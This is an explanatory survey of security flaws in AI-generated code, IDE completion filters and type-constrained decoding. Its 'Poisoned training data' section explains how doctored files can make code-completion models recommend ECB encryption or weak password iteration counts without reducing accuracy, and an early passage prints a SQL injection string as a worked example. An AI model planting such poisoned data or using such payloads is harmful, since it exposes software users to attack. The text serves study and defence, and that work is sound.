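A program can use genuine packages and real functions, compile without a warning, pass its tests, and still give an attacker a way in. Suppose the bank needs Java code that looks up a customer's account in a database. The programmer can build the query by joining pieces of text:

```java
Statement st = db.createStatement();
ResultSet rows = st.executeQuery(
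    "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + name + "'");
```

The alternative is a parameterised query, which has a gap where the name belongs and receives the name separately:

```java
PreparedStatement st = db.prepareStatement(
    "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE owner = ?");
st.setString(1, name);
ResultSet rows = st.executeQuery();
```

If a customer types `Ana` into the bank's web form, both versions return Ana's account. If someone types `x' OR '1'='1`, the first version sends the database this command:

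```sql
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE owner = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after `x` ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since `'1'='1'` is always true, the query returns every account in the bank. The parameterised version searches for a customer whose name is the entire input and finds none. Security engineers call this flaw SQL injection, after the query language SQL.

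The type checker accepts both versions. `executeQuery` takes a `String`, and joining two strings gives a `String`. The type shows that the value is text, but not whether the programmer or a stranger wrote it. A library could give trusted queries their own type so that the joined version would fail to compile, but Java's standard database library doesn't. A completion list after `db.` therefore correctly includes both `createStatement` and `prepareStatement`.

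Ordinary tests are little help, because the query built by joining strings works for a customer named Ana. A test that happened to use the name O'Brien would expose the problem, because the apostrophe breaks the command.

### Copilot in 2021

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, asked an early version of Copilot to complete 89 unfinished programs. They designed each one so that a naive completion could introduce a particular weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by MITRE. About 40 percent of the 1,689 programs produced from Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable.

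The main part of the test had 54 scenarios in C and Python, covering 18 weaknesses. Of the 1,084 programs in this part, 477 (44 percent) were vulnerable. Copilot's top suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios. In the three SQL injection scenarios, 33 of 57 programs were vulnerable.

The 40 percent figure doesn't describe Copilot's everyday output, because most code offers no opportunity for these mistakes. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites another study that found weaknesses in only about 2 percent of Copilot's answers to the HumanEval problems, which are unrelated to security.

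The figure may be too low for the scenarios it does cover. Pearce and colleagues checked each program only for the weakness its scenario was designed to elicit. They counted a suggestion as safe if it built a dangerous query but stopped before sending it. They also didn't check whether the programs worked, so a program that did nothing could count as safe.

*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that in a 2023 repetition of the experiment, the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.5 to 27.3 percent. The starting figure is below 40 percent, so the repetition probably covered only some of the scenarios.

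### Current models

Newer benchmarks run the generated code twice, once with ordinary tests and once with an attack. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models this way on CWEval, a set of 119 short functions in five languages. Each model wrote every function 100 times. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed the attack test ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

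Newer models were safer overall, but some flaws hardly changed. Almost every model still wrote user input into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Newer models also introduced some flaws. In one task, older models searched for plain text, while the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the search term as a pattern. Some patterns take so long to match that an attacker can stall the program with one request.

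Larger tasks give much worse results. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 vulnerabilities from real projects, removed the faulty code and had a coding agent rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. They made three tasks from each vulnerability (a function, a whole file and a larger part of the project), 450 in total. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether the original attack still succeeded.

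The six agents produced working code for 74 to 91 percent of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best at producing code that both worked and was secure, at 25.1 percent of the tasks, and the others ranged from 16.4 to 24.7 percent. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) had found similar results on 186 tasks from real projects, where agents solved more than half but failed over 70 percent of the security tests.

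GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both 2026 studies, wrote working but insecure code 13 percent of the time on the short functions and about 64 percent of the time on Wu and colleagues' tasks. Since the model is the same, most of the difference must come from the tasks and how the researchers ran it. Wu and colleagues chose places where a developer had already introduced a vulnerability, and favoured large projects and complicated fixes. Some agents also appeared to reproduce the original project from memory, including the vulnerability. Neither percentage is an estimate of how much AI-written code is insecure in general.

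The rates in Wu and colleagues' study also depend heavily on the kind of flaw:

| What the secure code has to do | Vulnerabilities | Working and secure, average of six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the program's memory | 24 | 34.3% |
| Keep file names inside the permitted folder | 24 | 24.3% |
| Keep user input out of commands and queries | 40 | 23.9% |
| Rebuild stored objects only from trusted data | 7 | 19.0% |
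| Check who may perform an action | 24 | 18.3% |
| Reject unsuitable input | 16 | 14.6% |
| Refuse to contact forbidden addresses | 7 | 2.4% |
| Withhold private information | 8 | 0.7% |

Agents did best where the defence is part of careful programming in any project, such as checking that an index lies inside an array. They did worst where it depends on a policy that the description doesn't state. For example, an agent can't learn which bank employees may see a customer's balance by working carefully on the code of `Account`. Cryptography may be another weakness, since five models in *RealSec-bench* (2026) had a success rate of zero on cryptography tasks from Java projects.

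One of Wu and colleagues' cases closely resembles the two database queries. The agent Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java service that imports files in YAML, a text format for data. It called `new Yaml().load(text)`, a real method that reads the file correctly. But by default, a file can specify which Java classes this YAML library creates objects from, so an attacker can upload a file that runs harmful code. Kimi-K3 compiled the project and wrote 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's `SafeConstructor` instead, and their code passed both sets of tests.

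Asking for secure code helps. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence requesting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, with almost no loss of functionality. Two other models gained 16 to 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. Most tasks still lacked a solution that was both working and secure, and the reminder did little to prevent flaws involving private information or forbidden addresses.

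Library design can prevent some of these mistakes. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested model-written code that checks the signature on a login token. In Go, 73 percent of the working programs were insecure because they accepted tokens signed with an algorithm other than the intended one. In Python the figure was 4 percent, because the Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithms before it reads a token. Code without this safeguard wouldn't run, so getting it right in Python took no extra knowledge of security.

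### Experiments with programmers

Benchmarks leave out the programmer, who might reject a bad suggestion or might have made the same mistake alone. Several controlled experiments have compared people working with and without an assistant, and their results conflict.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short tasks that each involved a common security mistake. The 33 who could use OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure answers to four of the five tasks than the others did. In the database task, 36 percent of the Codex group wrote code open to SQL injection, usually because Codex had built the query by joining strings.

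The share of the unassisted group that made this mistake is less certain, because Perry and colleagues give it as 7 percent in their text and 21 percent in their results table. In a group of 14, that is one person or three. If it was three, the gap between the groups would no longer be statistically significant. Across all five tasks, the effect of having the assistant narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

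Sandoval and colleagues found little harm when they asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C, half of them with suggestions from a smaller Codex model. The assisted group made serious security mistakes at a rate at most 10 percent higher than the others. In the assisted group's code, 63 percent of the bugs were in parts the students wrote themselves.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional Java developers each do one task with Copilot and another without it. In the harder task, getting permission to read a user's Gmail inbox, 20 of the 22 programs written with Copilot worked, compared with 10 of the 22 written without it. But Copilot made no significant difference to security, and none of the programs in either task was fully secure.

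*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 159 developers, most of them freelancers, built a small web application in Python with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid one. Jost and colleagues scored the working programs from 0 to 5, with one point for each common vulnerability avoided. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, and the differences were not statistically significant. Developers with more programming experience tended to score higher. SQL injection was more common without AI, the opposite of what Perry and colleagues found. It affected 21 percent of the programs written without AI, 7 percent with free Gemini and 14 percent with paid Gemini.

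| Experiment | Participants | Task | Security with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | five short security tasks | worse on four of five |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | one program in C, over two weeks | little different |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | two Java tasks using security libraries | no significant difference |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers | one web application, over two days | slightly better, not significant |

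Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. Perry and colleagues chose problems with an easy insecure answer, such as joining strings or using a weak source of random numbers, so accepting Codex's first answer was often enough to introduce a flaw. Writing a linked list in C involves few such easy insecure answers, and people make plenty of memory errors in C without an assistant. In Mousavi and colleagues' connection task, every program failed to check that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so Copilot could hardly have raised the failure rate.

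The instructions and the scoring differed too. Jost and colleagues asked everyone to pay attention to security, and Mousavi and colleagues told participants that they would evaluate it. Perry and colleagues said only that the problems were security-related. Both 2026 studies left out programs that didn't work, while Perry and colleagues kept every answer in their percentages. The assistants also changed, from 2022 Codex models to Gemini and a version of Copilot that used GPT-4o. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, argue that a fair comparison requires giving people and models the same task, instructions and environment.

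It is unclear from this evidence whether assistants make individual programmers write less secure code. There is stronger evidence that programmers misjudge how secure their code is. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did on every task. In Mousavi and colleagues' connection task, only one of the 22 Copilot users said their solution was insecure. An assistant can also increase the amount of insecure code even if the proportion of programs that are insecure stays the same, because more people finish a program that works well enough to use.

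### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also try to make a model prefer the insecure option. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is possible with two kinds of completion model. One followed the design of Pythia, which Microsoft had used in IntelliCode to rank Python suggestions. The other used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and wrote code token by token.

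One of their targets was the choice of encryption mode. ECB mode encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so patterns in the original remain visible. When Schuster and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on a small set of doctored files, the chance that it put ECB first rose from 0 to 100 percent. They could also limit the effect to a single project, where the chance rose to 73 percent while the model almost never put ECB first elsewhere. An attacker without access to the model could also shift its suggestions by placing such files in the public code used for training. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

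This poisoning attack doesn't work on an alphabetical completion list, because the list isn't learned from other people's code. When a learned model ranks the static list, poisoning can change only the order. It moves ECB, a real member of the encryption library, to the top, and the safer modes remain below it.

An attacker can also manipulate the values a generator writes. Another target for Schuster and colleagues was the number of times a program scrambles a password before using it as a key. Too low a number makes the password easier to guess. This attack didn't apply to Pythia, which suggested only names from a library, but it did apply to GPT-2, which could write any number.

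Even without an attacker, models are unreliable at choosing between safe and unsafe code. *TOSSS* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of snippets, one secure and one vulnerable. Their scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. A model scoring near 0.5 would be a poor choice for ranking suggestions by security.

Schuster and colleagues describe three kinds of existing defence: searching for small changes to the input that consistently alter the output, looking for unusual activity inside the model to identify poisoned files, and limiting the influence of rare features in the training data. They tested some of these and found them largely ineffective. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to today's assistants.

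People don't reliably catch the altered suggestions either. Jost and colleagues describe a later laboratory experiment in which Oh and colleagues studied 30 professional developers. Those who used a poisoned assistant were more likely to write insecure code.

### What security analysers add

A security analyser is a static analysis tool that searches code for known weaknesses. CodeQL, which Pearce and colleagues used, had 153 Python checks in its standard set at the time. An analyser finds SQL injection by following data from a source that an attacker controls, such as a web form, to a dangerous operation, such as `executeQuery`. It would report the joined query and accept the parameterised one.

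Such a tool shares several strengths of the symbol table. It normally gives the same report for the same code and rules, and it identifies the line and the rule behind each warning. It also applies a rule against ECB whether a programmer chose the mode, a model picked it up from old projects, or an attacker poisoned the model to suggest it.

But an analyser can't check whether code is secure in general, only whether it matches the patterns that someone has written down. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared two analysers with human judgements of generated code, 39 percent of which was vulnerable. CodeQL had a recall of 0.34, meaning that it found 34 percent of the vulnerable samples, and a precision of 0.67, meaning that 67 percent of its warnings were right. Semgrep, which also matches code against rules, had a recall of 0.54 and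 a precision of 0.52. For 100 samples, this works out at roughly:

| Analyser | Right warnings | False alarms | Vulnerable samples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 13 | 7 | 26 |
| Semgrep | 21 | 19 | 18 |

Semgrep flagged about 40 samples, almost exactly the number that were vulnerable, but only about half of its warnings were right. A study that reports only the total share of flagged code can therefore look accurate while misclassifying many programs. For this reason, *SecDrift* (2026), which checks generated code with Semgrep and the Python analyser Bandit, describes its "vulnerability rate" as a rate of warnings. The two tools agreed on only 363 of the 515 programs that the paper counted as vulnerable.

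Other comparisons give very different results. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that CodeQL agreed with manual inspection in 37 of 40 cases. The test favoured CodeQL because it covered specific weaknesses and used rules that earlier researchers had checked and helped correct. In the one false alarm, CodeQL flagged a formatting command that could in principle write past the end of its memory, but the value was always small enough to fit.

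*Broken by Default* (2026) used a much harder set of 90 flaws that a mathematical solver had shown to be possible. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged two of the 90 programs, both for a problem other than the proven flaw. CodeQL flagged none. Many of the flaws were overflows, in which the result of a calculation, such as the length of a piece of text, is too large for the computer to store. CodeQL's overflow rules look for data from an untrusted source or a known unsafe pattern, and these programs apparently contained neither.

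Analysers are weakest on the policies that current agents also tend to miss. A rule can detect that a web form feeds a query, but it can't determine from the code alone which employees may read the result. No automated tool existed to detect misuse of the protocol that Mousavi and colleagues' participants used to access Gmail, so two researchers had to review every program by hand.

A language model can act as a second reviewer, but its results aren't repeatable like the analyser's. After their experiment, Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to review 38 participants' code against good security practice. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified connection protocol, but only 42 percent of the missing checks on the server's name. In the Gmail task, it advised storing passwords and tokens more safely but didn't mention three other flaws.

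Using several models would produce secure solutions for more tasks, because the models make different mistakes. At least one of Wu and colleagues' six agents produced a working and secure solution for 44 percent of the tasks, compared with 25 percent for the best single agent. A programmer would still need a way to recognise a secure solution among the six. Wu and colleagues could do so because they had already written an attack for each vulnerability.

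## Google and JetBrains: checking a suggestion before showing it

An editor already has the tools to detect most code that won't compile, whereas detecting insecure code may require a specially written attack. With Copilot, the compiler reported a call to a nonexistent method only after the programmer had accepted the suggestion. Google and JetBrains check suggestions earlier, so their editors can discard a faulty one before the programmer sees it.

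### Google's hybrid of 2022

Google's internal completion tool combined a language model with rule-based code analysis, which the company calls a semantic engine. According to *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022), the model had about 0.5 billion parameters and read only 1,000 to 2,000 tokens around the cursor, so it could miss declarations elsewhere in the project and code written since its training. The semantic engine could help because it had access to the whole repository.

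For the ordinary completion list, the engine supplied the names and the model reordered them, much as in Microsoft's IntelliCode. The model generated several continuations of the line, and the tool used only the first token of each. It then moved at most three of these tokens to the top of the list, if the engine had also listed them. If the model's top suggestions after `acct.` were `getBalance`, `deposit` and `withdraw`, only `deposit` and `withdraw` would move to the top, because `getBalance` isn't on the engine's list.

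Of the completions that programmers accepted, reranking moved 28 percent up the list and 0.4 percent down. Programmers also typed over 10 percent fewer characters before accepting a name. The model typically returned its results in about 40 milliseconds, sooner than the engine, so reranking added no delay.

For whole lines, the model wrote the code and the engine checked it for unresolved names (`acct.getBalance()`), calls with the wrong number of arguments (`acct.deposit()`), and values of the wrong type (`int n = acct.deposit(x)`).

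The engine had to return a suggestion less than 100 milliseconds after a request, so it reused syntax trees it had already built.

In Go, about 8 percent of the model's suggestions contained compile errors. The checks removed 80 percent of these, so for every 100 suggestions the model made, the tool still showed about 1.6 that didn't compile.

Tabachnyk and Nikolov report that the acceptance rate for single-line suggestions rose 1.9-fold in the six weeks after Google introduced the checks, compared with 1.3-fold in languages without them. They presume that programmers had come to trust the tool more. Removing bad suggestions directly explains little of the rise. Even if programmers would have rejected all of the 6.4 percent of suggestions that the checks discarded, removing them would raise the acceptance rate only 1.07-fold. Trust is a reasonable explanation for the rest, but Google didn't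 assign languages to the two groups at random, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

After these changes, programmers accepted 25 percent of single-line suggestions and 34 percent of longer ones. Google also compared more than 10,000 programmers who had the tool with a control group and found that the time between builds and tests was 6 percent shorter for those with the tool. That result covers the model and the engine together, so it doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

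### Google's tool in 2026

*Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool with a larger model that reads up to about 8,000 tokens and writes up to 128. Much of the paper is about speed. For example, if the model has suggested `Build()` after `B` and the programmer types a `u`, the tool trims the old suggestion instead of requesting a new one. This saves time and stops the suggestion from flickering between `Build()` and an alternative such as `Bundle()`. The tool also adds recent edits and similar passages from other open files to the model's input.

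The paper doesn't mention semantic checks, so it is unclear whether they are still used. The latest sign of them is in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), which reports a Google experiment from the summer of 2024 and still calls the feature "hybrid semantic" completion. In June 2024, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) credited the feature's progress to better models, better context and a better interface.

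Google did remove a different filter from a related tool, which adjusts code after a programmer pastes it. *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool used to hide suggestions the model gave a low probability, but that better models made this unnecessary. Google may have concluded the same about semantic checks, or it may consider them too familiar to describe again.

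Google mainly tracks two figures for completion. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number accepted or rejected, and a rejection counts only if the suggestion was visible for at least 750 milliseconds. The other figure is the share of new code that comes from accepted suggestions:

share = accepted characters / (typed + pasted + accepted characters).

In March 2025 the acceptance rate was 45 percent and the share was 28.7 percent. Excluding pasted code from the denominator raises the share to 70.6 percent, so comparisons between companies depend heavily on whether each one counts pasted code.

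Neither figure measures whether the code is right. Reusing earlier suggestions raised the acceptance rate by 17 percent, although it mostly changed when suggestions appeared and how steady they were. In the pasting tool, keeping suggestions on screen for at least two seconds raised acceptance by 30 percent. Programmers also change or delete much of what they accept. Nguyen and colleagues report that 54 percent of the characters inserted by ordinary code completion remained after 30 minutes.

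Tabachnyk and colleagues call these figures proxies and prefer to measure productivity by the number of finished changes a programmer submits each month. They report a 17.5 percent increase, but for a separate feature that edits code on request. Their method compares people who start using a feature with people who don't, which doesn't work for completion because it appears automatically. In the 2024 experiment by Paradis and colleagues, 96 engineers worked on the same task, and those with three AI features, including completion, finished in about 21 percent less time, with a wide margin of error. The three features were tested together, so it is unknown how much completion contributed.

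### JetBrains' full-line completion

JetBrains runs a much smaller model on the programmer's own computer. Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues (2024), in *Full Line Code Completion*, describe how it suggests the rest of the current line:

1. The model, which has 100 million parameters, develops several likely continuations at once, and the tool keeps those that reach the end of the line.
2. Filters remove dangerous commands, passwords, profanity and continuations with a low score.
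3. The editor's code analysis removes lines with unresolved names, mismatched types or the wrong number of arguments.
4. The tool picks the highest-scoring line that is left, closes any open brackets or quotation marks, and displays the line in grey.

The correctness check is the slowest filter, so it runs last, and it has a time limit. If it can't determine whether a suggestion is correct, the programmer doesn't see that suggestion. The whole process takes 150 milliseconds on average.

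Removing one suggestion can cause the editor to show another. Suppose the programmer wants to deposit `x`, and the model gives `acct.getBalance();` a probability of 0.4, `acct.withdraw(x);` 0.3 and `acct.deposit(x);` 0.2. The filter discards `getBalance` because it won't compile, so the editor shows `withdraw`, which compiles but takes money out of the account. Without the filter, the editor would have shown `getBalance`, and the compiler would have rejected it.

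JetBrains had been less strict about its classic completion list, which deliberately includes some invalid names. In a 2021 account of the list, JetBrains gave correctness as the primary requirement for candidates, then called it "overrated". Some programmers insist on inserting a method that returns nothing where the code needs a value, then delete or rewrite it. The different policies make sense because a programmer can skip an odd name in a list, but grey text usually offers only one suggestion, so an invalid one takes the place of anything better.

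Semenkin and colleagues found that the correctness filter removed only 1 percent of valuable suggestions, and they advertise the tool as "suggesting only valid code". What "valid" covers depends on the language. When the feature launched for most languages, JetBrains (2024) explained that each language had its own checks and that most, but not all, had a check for names that don't exist.

In tests with users, full-line completion raised the share of Python code written with any kind of completion from 17 to 22 percent. The share of its suggestions that programmers accepted ranged from 18 percent in C and C++ to 38 percent in Python and Go. These tests compared editors with and without the whole feature, so they don't isolate the effect of the filter.

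### Checking half-written code

A completion tool often has to check a suggested line in a file that doesn't compile. If the programmer hasn't closed the brackets of `payIn`, a filter that required the whole file to compile would hide every suggestion that didn't close them. The filter must instead check whether the suggestion adds an error, which may be impossible when the surrounding code is unfinished. For example, if the programmer has written `acct` but not its type, no analysis can determine whether `acct` has a `deposit` method.

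The programmer may also be about to fix an error. For example, someone may write the call `logDeposit(acct, x);` before defining the function `logDeposit`. A check for unresolved names would discard that line as a suggestion, even though the programmer wants it.

Programmers often use a library before adding the `import` line that makes it available. To handle this, Semenkin and colleagues at JetBrains deleted each import with a probability of 50 percent during training, so the model learned to suggest library names that the file hadn't imported yet. The editor can then add the missing import.

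The time limit also leaves some cases undecided. A check that runs out of time has the same effect as one that fails, so a valid suggestion may appear on a fast computer but not on a slow one.

Google's and JetBrains' tools at least check finished lines. A checker that runs after every token has to work with even less complete code.

### Strict and lenient filters

A filter can only remove suggestions, so its designer mainly has to decide what to do with those the checker can't evaluate. A strict filter hides them, which may leave the programmer with no suggestions, while a lenient one shows them and lets some errors through.

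Here is an example with invented numbers. A model makes ten suggestions, each at a different place in a program. Seven are valid and three are not. The checker passes four of the valid ones and rejects two of the invalid ones. It can't decide about the other four, of which three are valid. The programmer wants four of the ten suggestions and accepts those whenever they appear. Three of the wanted suggestions pass the check, and one is undecided. Precision is the share of displayed suggestions that are valid:

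| Filter | Shown | Valid | Precision | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | 70% | 4 | 40% |
| Lenient (hides only rejected lines) | 8 | 7 | 88% | 4 | 50% |
| Strict (shows only passed lines) | 4 | 4 | 100% | 3 | 75% |

The strict filter has the best precision and acceptance rate, but the programmer gets a smaller amount of useful code with it than with no filter. A company that judged its tool by acceptance rate alone would still choose the strict filter.

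JetBrains has seen a similar pattern with a second filter, which learns from past behaviour to predict whether a programmer will accept a suggestion. According to JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025), the filter takes up 2.5 megabytes and runs in one or two milliseconds. Its inputs include typing speed and whether the names in the suggestion resolve, so static analysis supplies only one input among many. In early tests the filter raised the acceptance rate by about 50 percent without reducing the share of code written with completion.

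Later results were less favourable. de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, tested such a filter on JetBrains' cloud service, which uses a larger model:

| Language | Change in acceptance rate | Change in share of code completed |
|---|---|---|
| Java | +46.5% | −9.6% |
| Python | +32.9% | −14.0% |
| Kotlin | +47.6% | −13.9% |

None of the drops in completed code was statistically significant, but each group had only 62 to 151 users, and the drops were similar in all three languages. Fixed rules against code that doesn't compile still applied alongside the learned filter. Across the service, programmers saw only 31 percent of the model's completions and accepted 31 percent of those, or about one in ten overall.

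JetBrains now lets programmers choose how strictly the cloud service filters suggestions. Its September 2026 help page, *Code completion*, lists three settings. "Focused", the default, excludes code that might be incorrect. "Balanced" has softer filters, and "Creative" turns all filters off, which removes any assurance that the names in a suggestion exist.

Some bad suggestions pass even the strictest correctness check. In *Mellum*, Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) report that an early version of the cloud model sometimes filled an empty method with a line that raises a "not implemented" error, which is valid code but useless. To address this, they trained the model further on pairs of good and bad suggestions, which changes what the model writes rather than what the editor hides.

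For some edits, JetBrains needs no filter because the editor makes the change itself instead of inserting code the model wrote. JetBrains' *Next Edit Suggestions* (2025) describes a feature that proposes changes to existing code. If it suggests renaming `deposit` to `payIn`, the editor uses its own Rename command, which finds the method's uses and updates them, even in other files. The programmer still has to decide whether the new name is a good one. JetBrains is adding more such commands slowly, because even the best models struggle when they have many tools to choose from.

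## Type checks during generation

Google's and JetBrains' filters check a line after the model has finished it. If a call such as `acct.getBalance()` fails the check, they can only discard the line. Constrained decoding checks the code at every token and blocks any token that can't lead to valid code. The model then has to choose another, so a line that would have failed may still become a useful suggestion. The rules that Miranda-Pena and colleagues derived from library documentation worked this way but covered only library calls.

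### A completion list at every dot

Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors*, connected a language model to the kind of language server that supplies an editor's completion list. They call the method monitor-guided decoding. After `acct.` it works like this:

1. The model writes a dot after an object, and a small program, the monitor, asks the language server which members the object has. For `acct` these are `balance`, `deposit` and `withdraw`, if we ignore inherited methods.
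2. The monitor allows only tokens that fit the start of one of these names. It reduces the probability of every other token to practically zero.
3. If the model writes only part of a name, such as `dep`, the monitor keeps the part that is still missing, `osit`.
4. When the name ends, for example with an opening bracket, the monitor waits for the next dot.

In the earlier Copilot example, step 2 removes `get`, which had a probability of 0.21, and the probability of `deposit` rises from 0.56 to 0.71. The model then chooses among names that static analysis supplied, as IntelliCode's 2020 ranking model did, but it can also write the rest of the method.

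In one of Agrawal and colleagues' examples, a Java method uses the class `ServerNode.Builder`, which is declared in another file. Without access to that file, two models generated calls to `host` and `port`, which the class doesn't have. With the monitor on, one of the models, SantaCoder, generated calls to members that do exist, and its code matched the original.

In a larger test, Agrawal and colleagues had models complete 1,420 methods from 100 Java projects. With the monitor, the share of cases in which at least one of six attempts compiled rose from 60 to 73 percent for SantaCoder, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and from 63 to 74 percent for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which has 175 billion. The small model with the monitor thus did better than the large one without it. The completions also became slightly more like the original code. On average, SantaCoder's best attempt reproduced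 the first 32 percent of the original without the monitor and the first 34 percent with it.

Many attempts still failed to compile because the monitor checks only the name after a dot, so it allows calls with the wrong argument type, such as `acct.deposit("ten")`. If a single token contains both the end of a name and the code that follows, the monitor doesn't check that code. Agrawal and colleagues also warn that the analysis in editors relies on heuristics, which sometimes suggest wrong names or leave out right ones.

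Static analysis can also help before or after the model writes. *STALL+* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three uses of it on about 4,500 unfinished lines of Java and Python: adding declarations from other files to the prompt, blocking tokens during generation, and filtering finished suggestions. Adding declarations helped most and filtering helped least. The best pair combined declarations with blocking for Java and with filtering for Python. Liu and colleagues attribute the Python result to the difficulty of analysing Python without running it.

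### Judging half a program

Mündler and colleagues extended the check from single names to the types in the whole program. Their decoder runs this loop:

1. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token.
2. The decoder draws one token at random according to these probabilities.
3. A checker tests whether the program so far, including the new token, can still become a well-typed program.
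4. If it can, the decoder keeps the token and returns to step 1. If it can't, the decoder sets the token's probability to zero and returns to step 2.
5. The decoder lets the model end the program only when the program is complete and well-typed.

Returning to step 2 is rare, and it takes little compute because the model doesn't have to run again. With Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the first token drawn passed the check 99.4 percent of the time. Earlier systems tested every token in the vocabulary at each step. When Mündler and colleagues tried that with their type checker, every task ran past the five-minute limit.

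An ordinary type checker can't do step 3 because it reports errors in half-written programs and would reject nearly every token. Step 3 needs a test of whether a partial program belongs to the prefix language Lᵖ, the set of all beginnings of valid programs.

The TypeScript line that breaks off after `parseInt(num` shows what such a test involves. Here it is in a simplified function:

```typescript
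function isInteger(text: string): boolean {
    const num = Number(text);
    return parseInt(num
```

Mündler and colleagues consider five ways to continue:

| Continuation | Grammar check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | reject | reject | the bracket is still open |
| `ber` | accept | reject | nothing called `number` exists |
| `()` | accept | reject | a number is not a function |
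| `, 10)` | accept | reject | `parseInt` would receive a number |
| `.toString()` | accept | accept | turns the number into text |

CodeLlama 34B, an open model from Meta, wrote `, 10)` without the type check and `.toString()` with it.

### States and a search through types

The checker is a prefix automaton, a machine that reads the program one character at a time and keeps a set of states. Each state represents one possible interpretation of the text so far and records the declared names, their types, and the type required at the current position. After `parseInt(num`, one state records that `num` refers to a number inside an argument that must be a string. If the program had also declared a string called `numText`, another state would treat `num` as the beginning of that name.

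Write I for the automaton's starting states, F for its accepting states (those in which the program is complete), and γ(q, s) for the states it can reach from q by reading the text s. The automaton has the prefix property if

for every q in γ(I, s), there is some s′ such that γ(q, s′) contains a state in F.

In words, every state it can reach has a path to a complete program. Step 3 therefore only has to check whether any state is left after the new token. If so, the program can still be completed. Otherwise, the decoder rejects the token.

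The automaton is hard to build because it must drop a state as soon as the required type is out of reach. To find out whether a number can become text, the checker searches a graph whose points are types and whose arrows are operations that turn a value of one type into a value of another. From `number`, the arrow `.toString` leads to `() => string`, the type of a function that takes no arguments and returns text. Calling that function leads to `string`, the goal. The search marks each type it has visited so that it doesn't go in circles.

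The checker's search for a path from one type to another could continue forever, because every TypeScript value has a method called `valueOf`, which returns the value itself. If `f` is a function of type `() => string`, then `f.valueOf` has the type `() => () => string`, and each further `.valueOf` makes the type longer. The search therefore skips most types that are more complicated than its starting and target types. The checker remains sound because any path it finds is real, but it may miss a valid program that needs one of the skipped types.

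Mündler and colleagues' type checker covers only part of TypeScript. It has about 11,000 lines of code, while TypeScript's own compiler has more than 427,000. The checker accepts only a subset of well-typed programs, so every finished program is well-typed, but the model can't write some valid programs. Accepting a superset instead would let the model write every valid program, along with some invalid ones. Mündler and colleagues also required the model to state some types that TypeScript lets programmers omit, such as those of function parameters, because programs without them often failed to compile.

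### Fewer compile errors, slightly more correct programs

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems. Type errors caused 94 percent of the compile errors and grammar errors only 6 percent, so a perfect grammar check would have removed few of them. When the models wrote programs from a description, the type check cut compile errors by 75 percent on HumanEval and 56 percent on MBPP.

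Functional correctness rose much less, by 3.5 to 5.5 percent in relative terms for writing new programs and translating them from Python, because most wrong programs already compile. Without the check, Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six models, solved 79.6 percent of the HumanEval tasks, and only 2.7 percent of its programs failed to compile. Making all of those programs correct would have raised its score by at most 2.7 percentage points, and the actual increase was 2.2 points.

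The gain was larger, 37 percent on average, when the models had to repair programs that didn't compile. Every program in this task starts with an error that the checker may help remove.

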